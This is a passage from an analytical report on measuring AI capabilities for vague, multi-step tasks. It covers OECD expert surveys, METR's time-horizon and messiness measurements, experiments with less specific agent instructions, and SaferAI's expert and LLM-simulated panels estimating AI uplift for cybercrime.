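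The lists of steps have the same weakness. An expert can, without contradiction, believe that AI can do every step on a list and doubt that it can do the whole task. This may have happened with the manicure, where both the robotics specialists and the other experts thought that AI could feasibly handle the physical side, but the average rating for the complete task was only 35%. Safety concerns could also explain some of that difference, and the survey did not ask the experts how much they had lowered their ratings for errors that build up. The experts recommended that the OECD also try tasks with other structures, such as stages that run in parallel.

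### Rating capabilities instead of tasks

In September 2022 the OECD used the same tasks but asked the experts to rate the separate capabilities each one required, such as understanding language, retrieving information or planning, rather than whether AI could do the whole task. The organisers hoped this would let the experts concentrate on the technology instead of the details of unfamiliar jobs. They also supplied videos and a revised analysis of each task.

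They kept nine of the 13 tasks, dropping the written ones and those with limited descriptions. This made sense for a detailed exercise, but it meant the second study could not follow up the link between short descriptions and high ratings.

The OECD took 18 capabilities from a 2017 McKinsey Global Institute report and chose the few that seemed most relevant to each task. For each chosen capability, the experts rated current AI on a three-level scale, with the top level roughly human. They then rated what the task required of a human worker. An expert's score for a task was the share of these capabilities in which AI met or exceeded the requirement.

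As Kalamova acknowledges, this scoring treats all capabilities as equally important. If an expert thinks that AI meets the requirement in four of the five capabilities listed for a task, the score is 80%, even if the result depends on the fifth. For the e-mail to the manager, a system with excellent grammar could score well even if it couldn't work out what to do about the complaints. The scores agreed with the first study's ratings for some tasks and moved in a different direction for others. Nobody had tested an AI system on the tasks, so there was no way to tell which set of numbers was better.

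Much of the experts' confusion came from the definitions. The example for the lowest level of "natural language generation" was the results of a web crawl, which involves finding text rather than writing it. The lowest level of "social and emotional sensing" had the same examples as ordinary sensory perception: detecting objects, lights and temperature. The scale referred to accuracy and complexity but did not specify how much of either each level required, and its human level did not match the quartiles it also mentioned. The experts asked for at least five levels because current AI often fell between the three provided.

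Experts also had trouble interpreting the pair of questions. Some did not know whether to rate AI's planning in general or its planning in the specific task. Others wondered whether the system would work alone or assist a person, and whether doing "better" than a person meant being faster or making fewer mistakes. For tasks that involved dealing with people, some experts demanded more of a human worker than of a machine because customers forgive a machine more. That higher human requirement is harder for AI to match, even though AI's ability is the same. One answer option was "Capability not required for AI", but several experts wanted to say that AI lacked the capability, and many of them chose "Don't know" instead.

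The list also has a gap for vague office tasks, because none of the 18 capabilities covers noticing that an instruction is incomplete or deciding whether to ask about it. The closest is the top level of logical reasoning, which includes handling complex and possibly conflicting inputs. Dividing a task into familiar capabilities can therefore leave out the one that makes the task hard.

### From ratings to benchmarks

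Baret and colleagues conclude that the project could describe its experts' views in words but could not get adequate agreement in numbers. Kappa was generally low across the studies, but in the meetings the experts agreed in most cases about what AI could and could not do. Verbal agreement is easier to reach, since two experts may both say that AI struggles with complex assignments while one gives the complaints analysis 25% and the other 75%. Still, some of the numerical disagreement came from misunderstandings that the discussions cleared up, and from research results that only one or two people in the group had known about.

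Experts often said during a meeting how they would now change a rating, but none went back to the survey to do it, and the OECD stopped offering the option. Baret and colleagues think the surveys were too long to fill in twice. A Delphi exercise depends on a second round of estimates, which this one didn't have. The published percentages for the 13 tasks therefore reflect what the experts believed before they had heard one another's reasons.

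The OECD also had trouble recruiting experts. It wanted to update its measures every few years, but people with the right knowledge are scarce and busy. In 2022, it invited about 170 experienced computer scientists to rate AI on a school science test, and 18 completed the survey.

When the experts explained their ratings, they kept referring to benchmarks and other tests of AI systems that they happened to know. No one can know all of these tests, so the experts disagreed partly because they had read different results. The OECD decided to use the test results directly. Staneva, in *Overview*, calls such tests direct measures and expert ratings indirect ones, because the ratings ultimately rest on the tests. Direct measures are more objective, but they vary in quality and do not cover all the skills that people use at work. The OECD asked several of its raters to help select and organise the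 tests. Hernández-Orallo, who had given the lowest ratings, worked with Anthony Cohn on criteria for choosing good benchmarks, and Avrin, who had given the highest, helped classify formal evaluations of AI and robots.

Direct measures of AI performance were easiest to find for exams made up of written questions. Staneva and colleagues cite a 2023 test in which GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, scored 20 points above the pass mark on practice material for the American medical licensing exam. The OECD had no comparable test of whether AI could find the right files and advise a manager about complaints.

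The OECD therefore kept experts but changed their role. They would find and interpret test results, help to build the new measures, and give their own judgement only where direct measures did not exist. The foreword to the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* (2023) presents this as a combination of the two sources. Thirty computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists then helped to develop nine scales for broad human abilities, each with five levels, and another 25 researchers reviewed the scales in late 2024. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* explains that the middle levels often have standard benchmarks, while the upper levels include abilities that nobody has yet tested properly, for which the experts still supplied estimates. The OECD now publishes a short explanation of why its expert group chose the level assigned to current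 AI on each scale.

In a later paper, the OECD (2026) uses the scales to compare AI with whole occupations. It finds current AI closest to routine information processing and administrative work, and furthest from jobs that require contextual judgement and responsibility. The German office assignment includes both kinds of work, the first in the spreadsheets and the second in the advice to the manager, so a single figure for the occupation is a poor guide to how AI would do on the assignment.

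The OECD also planned to return to asking experts regularly. From 2026, a panel was to answer monthly questions about abilities that public benchmarks do not assess, and about signs that researchers were starting to work on those abilities.

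## Measured AI performance on messy and vaguely described tasks

There are no AI results to compare with the OECD panels' ratings of occupational tasks. The best-known measurements of AI on long computer tasks are METR's time horizons, which are the lengths of tasks that AI can complete at a given success rate. One of METR's short tasks is to pick out the shell script from four file names, which takes a person about three seconds. A 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, using rules inferred from examples. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster.

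The longer tasks take many steps, but they are barely under-specified. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the collection as self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a program can check. Evidence about vaguely described work has to come from the messier tasks in the collection and from experiments that change how much information the instructions contain.

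### How METR turns human times into a time horizon

METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and they earn bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than the others. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that one person finishes in an hour and another in four hours counts as a two-hour task.

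METR leaves out people's failed attempts because many people seemed to fail for reasons that don't apply to agents. Some may have got bored, and the pay scheme could make it worthwhile to give up early and start another task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* acknowledges that leaving out these attempts probably makes the longest tasks look shorter than they are, since the failure rate on those tasks was often above 50%.

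Agents then attempt each task six to eight times, and METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the human time for a task, while *h* and β are the two numbers that the fitting finds for the agent. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The other number, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting the probability to 80% gives *t* = *h* / 4^(1/β). If β is 0.86, the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, which is typical of METR's results. An agent with a 50% horizon of five hours would then succeed at 80% of one-hour tasks and 36% of ten-hour tasks. (Ord's assumption of a constant failure rate would give 87% and 25%.)

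The 80% horizon is calculated from a curve described by just two numbers, not measured separately. In a list of the method's limits for METR, one of the main researchers behind it notes that an agent's 80% horizon can fall when the agent improves on very long tasks, because the extra successes flatten the curve. This can happen even though the agent is no worse at short tasks. He thinks a 99% horizon would need about 300 varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. That standard would be hard to meet with vague tasks, because people can disagree about what counts as success.

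A 50% success rate at a given task length is an average over tasks that can have very different success rates. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, which was about its 50% time horizon at the time. GPT-5 succeeded every time on roughly a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An expert who watches it do one two-hour task five times in a row therefore learns a lot about its performance on that task but not much about how it will do on the next one.

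### The latest figures

In January, METR (2026) enlarged the collection from 170 to 228 tasks and estimated the horizons again. The table shows the 50% horizons in minutes.

| Model | Original tasks | Enlarged collection | Confidence interval, enlarged collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74–201 |
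| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170–729 |

GPT-5's measured time horizon rose by more than half, although the model was the same. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. METR attributes this drop mainly to the new tasks, which seem to have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. An expert estimate of GPT-5's horizon that matched METR's figure in December would have been far from the January figure.

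METR has updated its figures since January. In March, it corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had affected its values, and it has since added newer models. When it added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the existing tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next large update in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, and showed that some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

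Equal multiples of human time also don't represent equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) fitted a more flexible curve to the 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He found that difficulty for AI barely increases between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, then rises steadily for longer tasks. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though each is a tenfold increase. Extending the trend by counting doublings assumes that every doubling is equally hard.

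### Expert estimates inside the measurement

Time horizons rely partly on expert opinion. In the original study, 21 tasks had no usable human completion time, so METR's researchers estimated the times from looser trial runs and from similar tasks. Estimates are much more common among the long tasks that matter most for new agents. In the enlarged collection, METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

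One comparison suggests that such estimates can be far off. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark made from real problems in open-source software, includes experts' estimates of how long each repair would take. METR hired people to do four of the repairs that the experts had put at under 15 minutes. The repairs took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, with a geometric mean of 33 minutes, while METR had used about four minutes to represent that category. The experts were about right on two repairs they had estimated at one to four hours. Their estimates assumed an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the program, which explains part of the gap on the short repairs.

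These errors had a large effect on the measured rate of progress. With the experts' times, the horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for models from the same period on METR's own tasks. Underestimating the times only for short tasks makes weak models look weaker than they are, so later models seem to have improved more than they did.

METR's researcher argues that errors of this kind have little effect on the long-run trend. The tasks in the original study range in length by a factor of roughly 10,000, or about 13 doublings, and an error that doubled the latest model's horizon would add only one more. The same error matters far more over short periods. In the January table, the horizon increases by about 2.4 doublings from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Opus 4.5, both released in 2025. His colleague Tom Cunningham has pointed out that METR could be misjudging how much progress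 sped up in 2025 if its estimates for long tasks are systematically too high or too low.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), comes to a similar view. It treats the human times as uncertain, including the guesses for tasks that nobody completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. One untested bias is that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people. If so, the human times for those tasks would be too short, and AI would be progressing faster than the trend suggests.

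The measured length of a task also depends on who is timed. METR took a few real problems from its own software and timed both the engineers who maintained it and outside contractors. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. The agents succeeded roughly as often as the contractors' times would predict, and much less often than the engineers' times would predict. One problem was to write simple comments in ten files. It took an engineer five minutes and a contractor 93 minutes, and the agents never got it right in about 30 attempts.

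METR accordingly recommends reading a two-hour horizon as two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer. For the room bookings, a temp might need two hours for what takes the office manager ten minutes, because the temp must first find out what the manager already knows. By METR's measure, this is a two-hour task. Experts who interpret METR's figures as the manager's time will expect too much of the agents.

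### Sixteen kinds of messiness

METR's researchers noticed that agents did worse when feedback was unclear or when they had to look for information. To test this, two contractors and a researcher checked every task in the two sets of longer tasks for 16 features that METR calls messiness factors. A task scores one point for each factor it has.

Four of the factors come close to under-specification:

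- The instructions leave out part of what the score depends on, which makes the best course of action uncertain.
- A solution could meet the stated conditions and still be useless for the implied purpose, and the scoring takes this into account. METR's example is a small language model that scores well but takes a minute to produce each piece of a word.
- The agent has no ready way to check its answer along the way.
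- The agent has to find out things that it could not be expected to know beforehand.

The room bookings would probably score on all four factors, and might also score for irreversible mistakes, since sent emails can't be taken back. But most of the other factors, such as opponents who exploit weak play, limited resources, and the need for the agent to improve itself, have little to do with vague instructions. Two tasks can therefore have the same messiness score even if only one is vague.

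The average messiness score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. METR estimates that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. For each additional point, the success rate was about 8 percentage points lower relative to what task length would predict, so a task scoring 8 would have a success rate nearly 40 percentage points below that of a task of the same length with average messiness. This is a rough guide, because messiness explained about a quarter of the variation that remained after accounting for length. METR also chose the messiness factors partly because agents seemed to struggle with them, so the relationship may be weaker for later models with different weaknesses.

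Agents improved about as fast on messy tasks as on clean ones. On tasks of less than an hour, the success rate rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the cleaner half. METR found no sign of a plateau on the messier tasks. This is good evidence that progress extended beyond the very cleanest problems, but weaker evidence about ordinary office work, because even the messier half consists mostly of technical tasks that a program can score.

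### Which result should be the headline?

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's main finding should have been that no model had succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of its tasks, which METR itself considers closer to real work. He is right that readers who see only METR's graph will get too favourable an impression of agents on realistic tasks. But the messier tasks also tend to be longer, so the 30% figure reflects length as well as messiness. Agents had gained 40 percentage points on short messy tasks by May 2025, so the best of them must have been succeeding at 40% or more of those. Long tasks probably explain much of the low success rate for the messier half as a whole.

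Witkin's other main objection is to the human times. METR recruited many of the people it timed through its own professional network, and it had only about three successful attempts per task. It also paid them by the hour, which rewarded slow work unless they expected to win a bonus. He adds that solutions to about a third of the tasks in METR's largest source are public, so models may have seen them in training. Some of these problems would change every horizon by the same factor and not affect the trend, but Witkin expects others to distort it. Specialists might finish the long tasks much faster than METR's contractors did, but they couldn't finish very short tasks much faster. That would make true progress slower than METR reports. ErnestScribbler's untested bias has the opposite effect, and there is no way to know which is larger without more human attempts on the long tasks.

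METR accepts much of this criticism in its own list of limits. Its researcher says he has no idea whether the true time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 is three and a half hours or six and a half. He also notes that any task a program can grade can be used to train AI, and that companies train their models heavily on such tasks. A benchmark made of these tasks will therefore tend to overestimate performance elsewhere unless it is more realistic than the companies' own training tasks, which is hard to achieve. In follow-up work, METR found that agents did substantially worse when they were scored on the whole result instead of by an automatic check.

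For computer work, the most important limit is that horizons differ between fields. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer use, where an agent must read the screen and click, partly because the agents saw poorly. The first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was just under five hours, so that ratio would put its horizon on visual computer use at three to seven minutes. The ratio comes from 2025 and may well have changed. Still, it shows that the same agent might manage the room bookings through text commands but fail at them on a web page with a pop-up calendar.

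In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally to argue that real work at these companies is messier than METR's tasks, and that the tasks agents complete there are far shorter. The length of task that agents could complete with 80% success in OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. These internal data are closer to what an employer would want to know, but staff choose which tasks to give an agent. If they hand over harder work as the agents improve, the success rate can stay flat while ability rises. METR avoids this problem by giving every agent the same tasks, but its tasks are less realistic.

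### Changing what the instructions reveal

All of these comparisons are between different tasks, so they can't isolate the effect of vague instructions. Isolating it requires giving agents the same task with more and less information.

METR once tested this on a small scale by making a task vaguer and messier. The original task was to search a set of folders and find out how many tasks the best agent had completed "according to the AR report". The altered instructions told the agent only to look in the folders, without naming the report. METR also replaced the file and folder names with meaningless ones. People took 53 minutes on the altered version, compared with 24 on the original, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%.

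The results differed because the original instructions called the document the "AR report", when its name was the "ARA report". o1 often searched for the exact words "AR report", found nothing and guessed. When the instructions didn't mention a name, it searched more broadly. The difference may be partly luck, since METR ran only about a hundred attempts. But an expert who judged the task by how confusing it is for a person would have predicted a change in the wrong direction.

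Some of METR's examples suggest that newer models are better at interpreting ambiguous requests. When asked for the tallest building in the world in 1972, GPT-4o in one run considered only buildings completed that year, whereas the later o1-preview considered every building standing by then. Agents of that period were worse at noticing that they lacked information. METR told them where to find the manual for an unfamiliar programming interface, but they typically guessed the commands first and read the manual only after an error, and a vague office request may never produce one.

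A larger experiment found little effect from vaguer instructions. *From Simple to Impossible* (Lovin and Wallsten, 2025), a study for the Technology Policy Institute, an American research organisation, tested six models. The agents used a browser to get data from the US government's map of broadband coverage. One version of the first task gave the web address and told the agent to click the "Download" button and download the most recent fibre data for Iowa. The vaguer version did not mention the button. Each model had 25 attempts at each version. The table shows how often the agent downloaded the right file and did nothing unnecessary.

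| Model | With the button | Without the button |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 80% | 44% |
| Claude 3.5 | 4% | 16% |
| Claude 3.7 | 4% | 20% |
| Claude 4 | 76% | 84% |
| Claude 4.5 | 72% | 60% |
| Gemini | 76% | 52% |
| Average | 52% | 46% |

In Lovin and Wallsten's statistical model, the vaguer version reduced success by 8.6 percentage points (*p* = 0.214). They conclude that the specificity of instructions has minimal effect, but the experiment is too small to establish that. With 150 attempts at each version, the simple averages are compatible with anything from a drop of about 17 points to a rise of about 5. The models' success rates also changed in different directions, and the OpenAI model's fall from 20 successes to 11 would be unusual if the missing words made no difference to it.

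The result also depends on the scoring. Many agents downloaded the correct file and then downloaded it again, or opened it without being asked to. If these attempts also count as successes, the average rises from about 81% with the button to about 87% without it. Lovin and Wallsten suggest that agents given vague instructions lack a clear stopping point. The vaguer wording seems to have led agents to take unnecessary steps more often than it led them to fail.

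This is compatible with the much larger drops that Huang and colleagues found. They removed the goal from some of their instructions, whereas Lovin and Wallsten removed one step of the method. An agent that knows which file it needs can find a download button by looking at the page, but it can't learn what the user wanted that way. "Vague instructions" covers both cases, so an expert's estimate for vague tasks is hard to use unless it specifies what is missing.

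The wording of Lovin and Wallsten's third task is more ambiguous than they allow for. They asked the agents to download "all the fiber data for Iowa" and meant every release since the map began. No agent did this in any attempt. Most took only the latest release, and Claude 4 often added summary files, which is a reasonable reading of "all". The researchers attribute the failure to agents' limited ability to handle tasks involving several years of data.

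The fourth task casts doubt on this. It asked how many locations in Iowa had gained fibre each year between December 2022 and December 2024, so the agents knew which years mattered. This time, Claude 4.5 downloaded data for all three years in every attempt, Claude 3.7 in 68% of attempts, and the other models in 16% to 64%. Evidently, at least some of the agents could collect several years of data when told which years to use. Lovin and Wallsten remark that the third prompt could perhaps have been clearer. Part of the effect they attribute to complexity is therefore an effect of under-specification.

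The experiment provides little evidence about whether agents ask good questions. When a model asked whether it should go on, the researchers replied, "Proceed with the next step," and they ended the run if it needed any other help. OpenAI's model constantly asked for permission, once asking whether it could click the download button after it had already done so. METR's original tasks don't provide this evidence either, because none of them involved a conversation with a person.

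### Complete and partial success

On both of the longer broadband tasks, no agent ever finished the job. By a looser standard, the agents made at least some progress in 85% of attempts at the third task and 59% at the fourth. Anyone who estimates how well agents do "multi-step data work" could defend a number near zero or a number above one half with the same results. In the fourth task, most attempts never got as far as the analysis. In nearly a third of them the agent missed at least one year of data, and Claude 3.7 and 4.5 often downloaded the same years again because they lost track of what they already had. Gemini's tools worked only in a browser, so it could not have done the analysis anyway. OpenAI's model and Claude 4 sometimes made a start, but they opened the large files one at a time in a spreadsheet program and did not write a script to process them. The partial scores would matter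 to a researcher who wanted help with collecting files, but a policy office that wanted the answer for Iowa got nothing. (These were models from 2024 and 2025. On the first task, complete failures fell from 76% of attempts with Claude 3.5 to 4% with Claude 4.5, so the success rates themselves are a poor guide to current agents.)

Partial credit can also hide how much work is left for a person. When METR tested agents on problems from its own software, a solution scored 1 if the engineers could accept it unchanged, 0.75 if it had trivial flaws, 0.25 if somebody had to fix something first and 0 if it needed a fundamental redesign. An average of 0.25 could mean that one solution in four was perfect and the rest needed a redesign, or that every solution needed some repair. An agent with the first pattern saves time if the good solutions are easy to identify, but an agent with the second always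 leaves work for a person.

Judging these solutions required people who knew the software. Scores from different METR engineers had correlations of 0.88 to 0.91, while scores from outside contractors had correlations of only 0.5 to 0.6. The engineers took three and a half minutes per solution, and the contractors took eight. If the same holds in an office, the manager would be a much more reliable judge of the finished calendar than an outside expert.

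METR's November update similarly relied on its own staff. Models had to design new tests of AI, a task with no answer key, and METR's researchers judged the results. Newsroom America reports that the staff found none of the designs useful. In another new task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These are only two tasks, and both are very different from office work, but they are closer to a vague request than anything in METR's original collection.

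## Security specialists estimate what AI models could do

Most benchmark tasks are clearly specified, so people usually have to infer from those results how a model would do on a vague project. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked security specialists to make this kind of inference as a numerical estimate. The project was a criminal group's attempt to write malicious software and get it working inside a large company. Professional forecasters in another study had put the group's chance of success without AI at 25%. The specialists estimated its chance with the help of a language model.

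The organisers, most of them at the research organisation SaferAI, chose five puzzles from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 security tasks, and ranked them by how long the fastest human team had taken, from seven minutes to five and a half hours. For each puzzle, the specialists assumed that it was the hardest one the model could solve and that the criminals had full access to the model. They therefore did not have to judge how good any real model was. Such estimates remain usable when a new model comes out, since readers only need to look up the hardest puzzle it solves. For the models of the time, the panel's answers came to between 30% and 35%.

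The two-hour workshop took place online, with 15 minutes for each puzzle. The specialists had seven and a half minutes to read a description and write an estimate, five minutes to discuss it and two and a half to revise it. The organisers wanted the discussion to clear up misunderstandings and spread evidence, and did not ask for a consensus. They split the panel into two groups, keeping colleagues from the same organisation apart.

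### From a puzzle to a project

A Cybench puzzle comes with a fixed set of files and a hidden answer, so a program can immediately check whether somebody has solved it. The criminals' project has neither, and they must decide what to build, fit the parts together and cope with defenders they can't see. A model that solves hard puzzles will help them a lot if such puzzles were what held them back, and very little otherwise.

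Two experts could agree on the 25% baseline and on what the model can do, and still give answers 33 points apart, if they disagree about how hard the technical puzzles are compared with the rest of the project. If the project succeeds only when both parts go well, and the two are independent, the baseline could be a 35% chance on the puzzles times a 71% chance on the rest, or 66% times 38%. A model that made success on the puzzles certain would raise the overall chance to 71% in the first case and to 38% in the second.

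In office work, too, an agent's ability to write very difficult spreadsheet formulas is weak evidence that it can sort out next week's room bookings, unless formulas were the obstacle. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts in AI risk and related fields. It concludes that benchmarks are most useful for showing that a capability exists, and much less useful for showing how likely its use is to succeed in practice.

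### Two groups, two answers

Nine specialists attended. Murray and colleagues excluded two who had misread the question, and two others left after the first hour, so only five people's answers remain for the hardest puzzle. The table gives each person's first estimate and the one after discussion.

| Group | Expert | Easiest puzzle, first | Easiest puzzle, second | Hardest puzzle, first | Hardest puzzle, second |
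|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 30% | 28% | 65% | 70% |
| A | 2 | 28% | 29% | – | – |
| A | 3 | 35% | 28% | 70% | 70% |
| A | 4 | 27% | 28% | 75% | 75% |
| B | 5 | 25% | 25.5% | 37% | 38% |
| B | 6 | 75% | 30% | – | – |
| B | 7 | 25.5% | 25.5% | 38% | 38% |

On the easiest puzzle, all seven ended within five points of one another. On the hardest, group A settled on 70% to 75% and group B on 38%. The average of the five final answers is 58%, nearly 12 points from the closest of them. According to the paper's summary, a model able to solve the whole benchmark would raise the criminals' chance to 40–65%, a range that contains none of the five answers. That range correctly describes the average, but a reader could easily mistake it for the range of expert opinion. The median is also a poor summary, because it is 70% but would have been about 38% if group A had lost one more member and group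 B one fewer.

In their written reasons, the groups disagreed about the project but hardly at all about the puzzles. Group A thought that many criminal groups have limited technical skill, so a model that supplied the missing skill would make a large difference, and that the harder puzzles came close to real conditions. Group B answered that real work of this kind is messy and full of connected problems, which isolated puzzles leave out, and that few people know how to get good work out of a language model. In terms of the calculation above, group A thought the puzzles accounted for a large share of the original difficulty, while group B thought the share was small.

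Expert 5, in group B, said they could not solve the second-hardest puzzle within four hours, but put the criminals' chance at only 35% and lowered it to 33% after discussion. On the hardest puzzle, the same expert wrote that the discussion had given them reason to think more about whether a puzzle resembled a real network and less about whether it was hard. Group A gave more weight to difficulty. Expert 4 found the second-hardest puzzle very impressive, though they did not follow every stage of it, and answered 60%. Two members of group A noted that they might be overrating the hardest puzzle. After discussion, one raised their estimate and the other did not change theirs.

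The discussions did some good. Expert 6 first answered 75%, which is exactly the chance of failure without a model, so this expert may have read the question backwards. The revised answer was 30%. But the discussions also seem to have pushed the groups' estimates apart. After each group had discussed only the first puzzle, all four people in group A gave higher first estimates for the second puzzle than all three in group B. If the organisers had assigned the seven experts to groups at random and the earlier discussion had no effect, every estimate in one group would have been higher than every estimate in the other in only 2 of the 35 possible divisions. This suggests that the discussion had an effect, though the groups may have contained different kinds of people from the start.

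Within each group, people's estimates moved closer together. On the second-hardest puzzle, Expert 3 started at 40%, while the others in group A started at 55% and 60%, and ended at 55%. The two remaining members of group B gave identical final answers on each of the last three puzzles. If the organisers had run only group B, they would have found nearly perfect agreement on 38%, which would have looked reliable. Group A alone would have given a figure of about 72%, which would have looked almost as reliable. Each OECD panel discussed its ratings in a single meeting, so no panel had separate groups to compare.

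### What the question left open

Some of the disagreement came from the wording. The specialists asked how strong the company's defences were, how well the average criminal group could use a language model and how long the group had. They also asked whether a model that "can solve" a puzzle does so every time or only once in several attempts. Murray and colleagues noticed that people were answering on different assumptions. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), later specified that the model solves the hardest puzzle it "can solve" more than nine times in ten, solves the easier ones too, and mostly fails at anything harder.

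The ranking of the puzzles was another weak point, since some puzzles take people a long time only because they are tedious. Expert 1 thought the third puzzle was one of these. The fastest team took two hours to solve it, compared with 42 minutes for the second puzzle, but the expert's final estimate fell only from 45% to 40%. Other puzzles depend on a small piece of specialised knowledge, so solving one shows little about a model's general ability.

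Several participants said afterwards that they had felt inclined to raise their estimates with each new puzzle because the puzzles came in order of difficulty. The steady rise in the estimates is therefore partly due to this ordering. Giving each group the puzzles in a different order would have shown how large the effect was.

### Counts spread more than probabilities

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a larger study from SaferAI and several partner institutions, gave people more time. Nine of the 43 specialists approached worked through a scenario in which criminals extort money from small companies. The scenario had ten parts, including the number of criminal groups, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at various stages and the damage done. For each part, the specialists considered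 five benchmark tasks of rising difficulty, so each person gave 50 sets of estimates. Each set contained a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay between them. The study used a modified Delphi procedure, with two rounds of estimates and a discussion led by superforecasters in between.

The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of groups or the damage, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder, while their disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same. Murray and colleagues think the growth partly reflects real uncertainty about what success on advanced tasks would mean in practice. They add that the contrast with probabilities may arise because a probability cannot exceed 100%. An expert who starts from a baseline of 50% can at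 most double it, but the same expert could multiply the number of criminal groups by twenty.

Even if the cause is only arithmetical, the consequences are serious, because total harm is the product of all the parts. If two experts agree on every probability, but one gives figures twice as high for the number of groups, the attempts per group and the damage per attack, that expert's total will be eight times as high. The hours an office agent saves or the errors it makes in a year are also estimated by multiplication, so a panel may agree on the chance that an agent handles one inbox correctly and still disagree widely on the yearly total the office needs.

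One expert gave the same answer for all five benchmark tasks on one part of the scenario, although a more capable model would be expected to help more. The expert may have been careless after dozens of similar questions, or may have concluded that none of the tasks had any bearing on that part, which would be an extreme version of group B's argument. Another expert gave a figure only a third of the baseline, which would mean that the model hindered the criminals. Murray and colleagues suspect that this expert overlooked the baseline.

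They also checked whether experts gave wider ranges of plausible values when their best guesses were far from everyone else's, since disagreement with the group is a reason to be less sure. For each expert, they calculated the rank correlation between the width of the range and the distance from the group's average. The correlations were between 0.08 and 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts widened their ranges when they disagreed with the group and others hardly did.

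### Panels made of language models

Expert panels are slow and expensive, and the second study needed estimates for eight more scenarios. Murray and colleagues therefore had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five security experts with different backgrounds. On the one scenario that the human panel had also assessed, the model's probabilities differed from the human ones by at most 15%, and by less than 6% on average. Its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Because the probabilities and quantities are multiplied together, the two panels' estimates of the increase in total harm could differ by more than a factor of ten. The simulated experts' estimates also varied less than the human experts' did, and they sometimes rated a more capable model as less helpful, even though their instructions should have prevented this.

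Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, repeated both studies with panels of five simulated experts, two rounds of estimates and a language model as mediator. Fritz had also worked on the second study. Rerunning the first workshop with GPT-5.1 took five minutes and cost $1.69. On average across the five puzzles, the two human groups' estimates differed by 16.6 points, while GPT-5.1's differed from group A's by 5.0 points and Claude Opus 4.1's by 12.8. Claude Opus 4.1's estimates were generally higher than group A's.

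GPT-5.1 was thus closer to group A than the two groups of specialists were to each other. By the same measure, it must have been at least 11.6 points away from group B, which is the 16.6-point gap between the groups minus the 5.0-point gap between GPT-5.1 and group A. If group B was right about the messiness of real work, the model made roughly the same error as group A.

Coming close to group A on five puzzles is also easier than it seems. Everyone started from a baseline of 25% and knew that the puzzles got harder. Someone who had never seen the puzzles could draw a straight line from 28% to 70% in equal steps and be about three points from group A's averages. They would need to know where to end the line, though, and the two human groups disagreed about that endpoint. The match between GPT-5.1 and group A is therefore mostly agreement on the endpoint.

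In the second study, Lorenz and Fritz's panels tracked the human medians well on probabilities but again differed from them on counts. The table shows the final medians for a model that can solve the hardest benchmark task.

| Quantity | Baseline without AI | Human panel | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of criminal groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per group in a year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

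The written reasons do not explain the difference, because both models listed much the same limits on growth, such as police action and a crowded market, but attached very different numbers to them. Reading experts' reasons can show that they are thinking about different things, as in the first workshop, but it helps less when they name the same considerations and weigh them differently.

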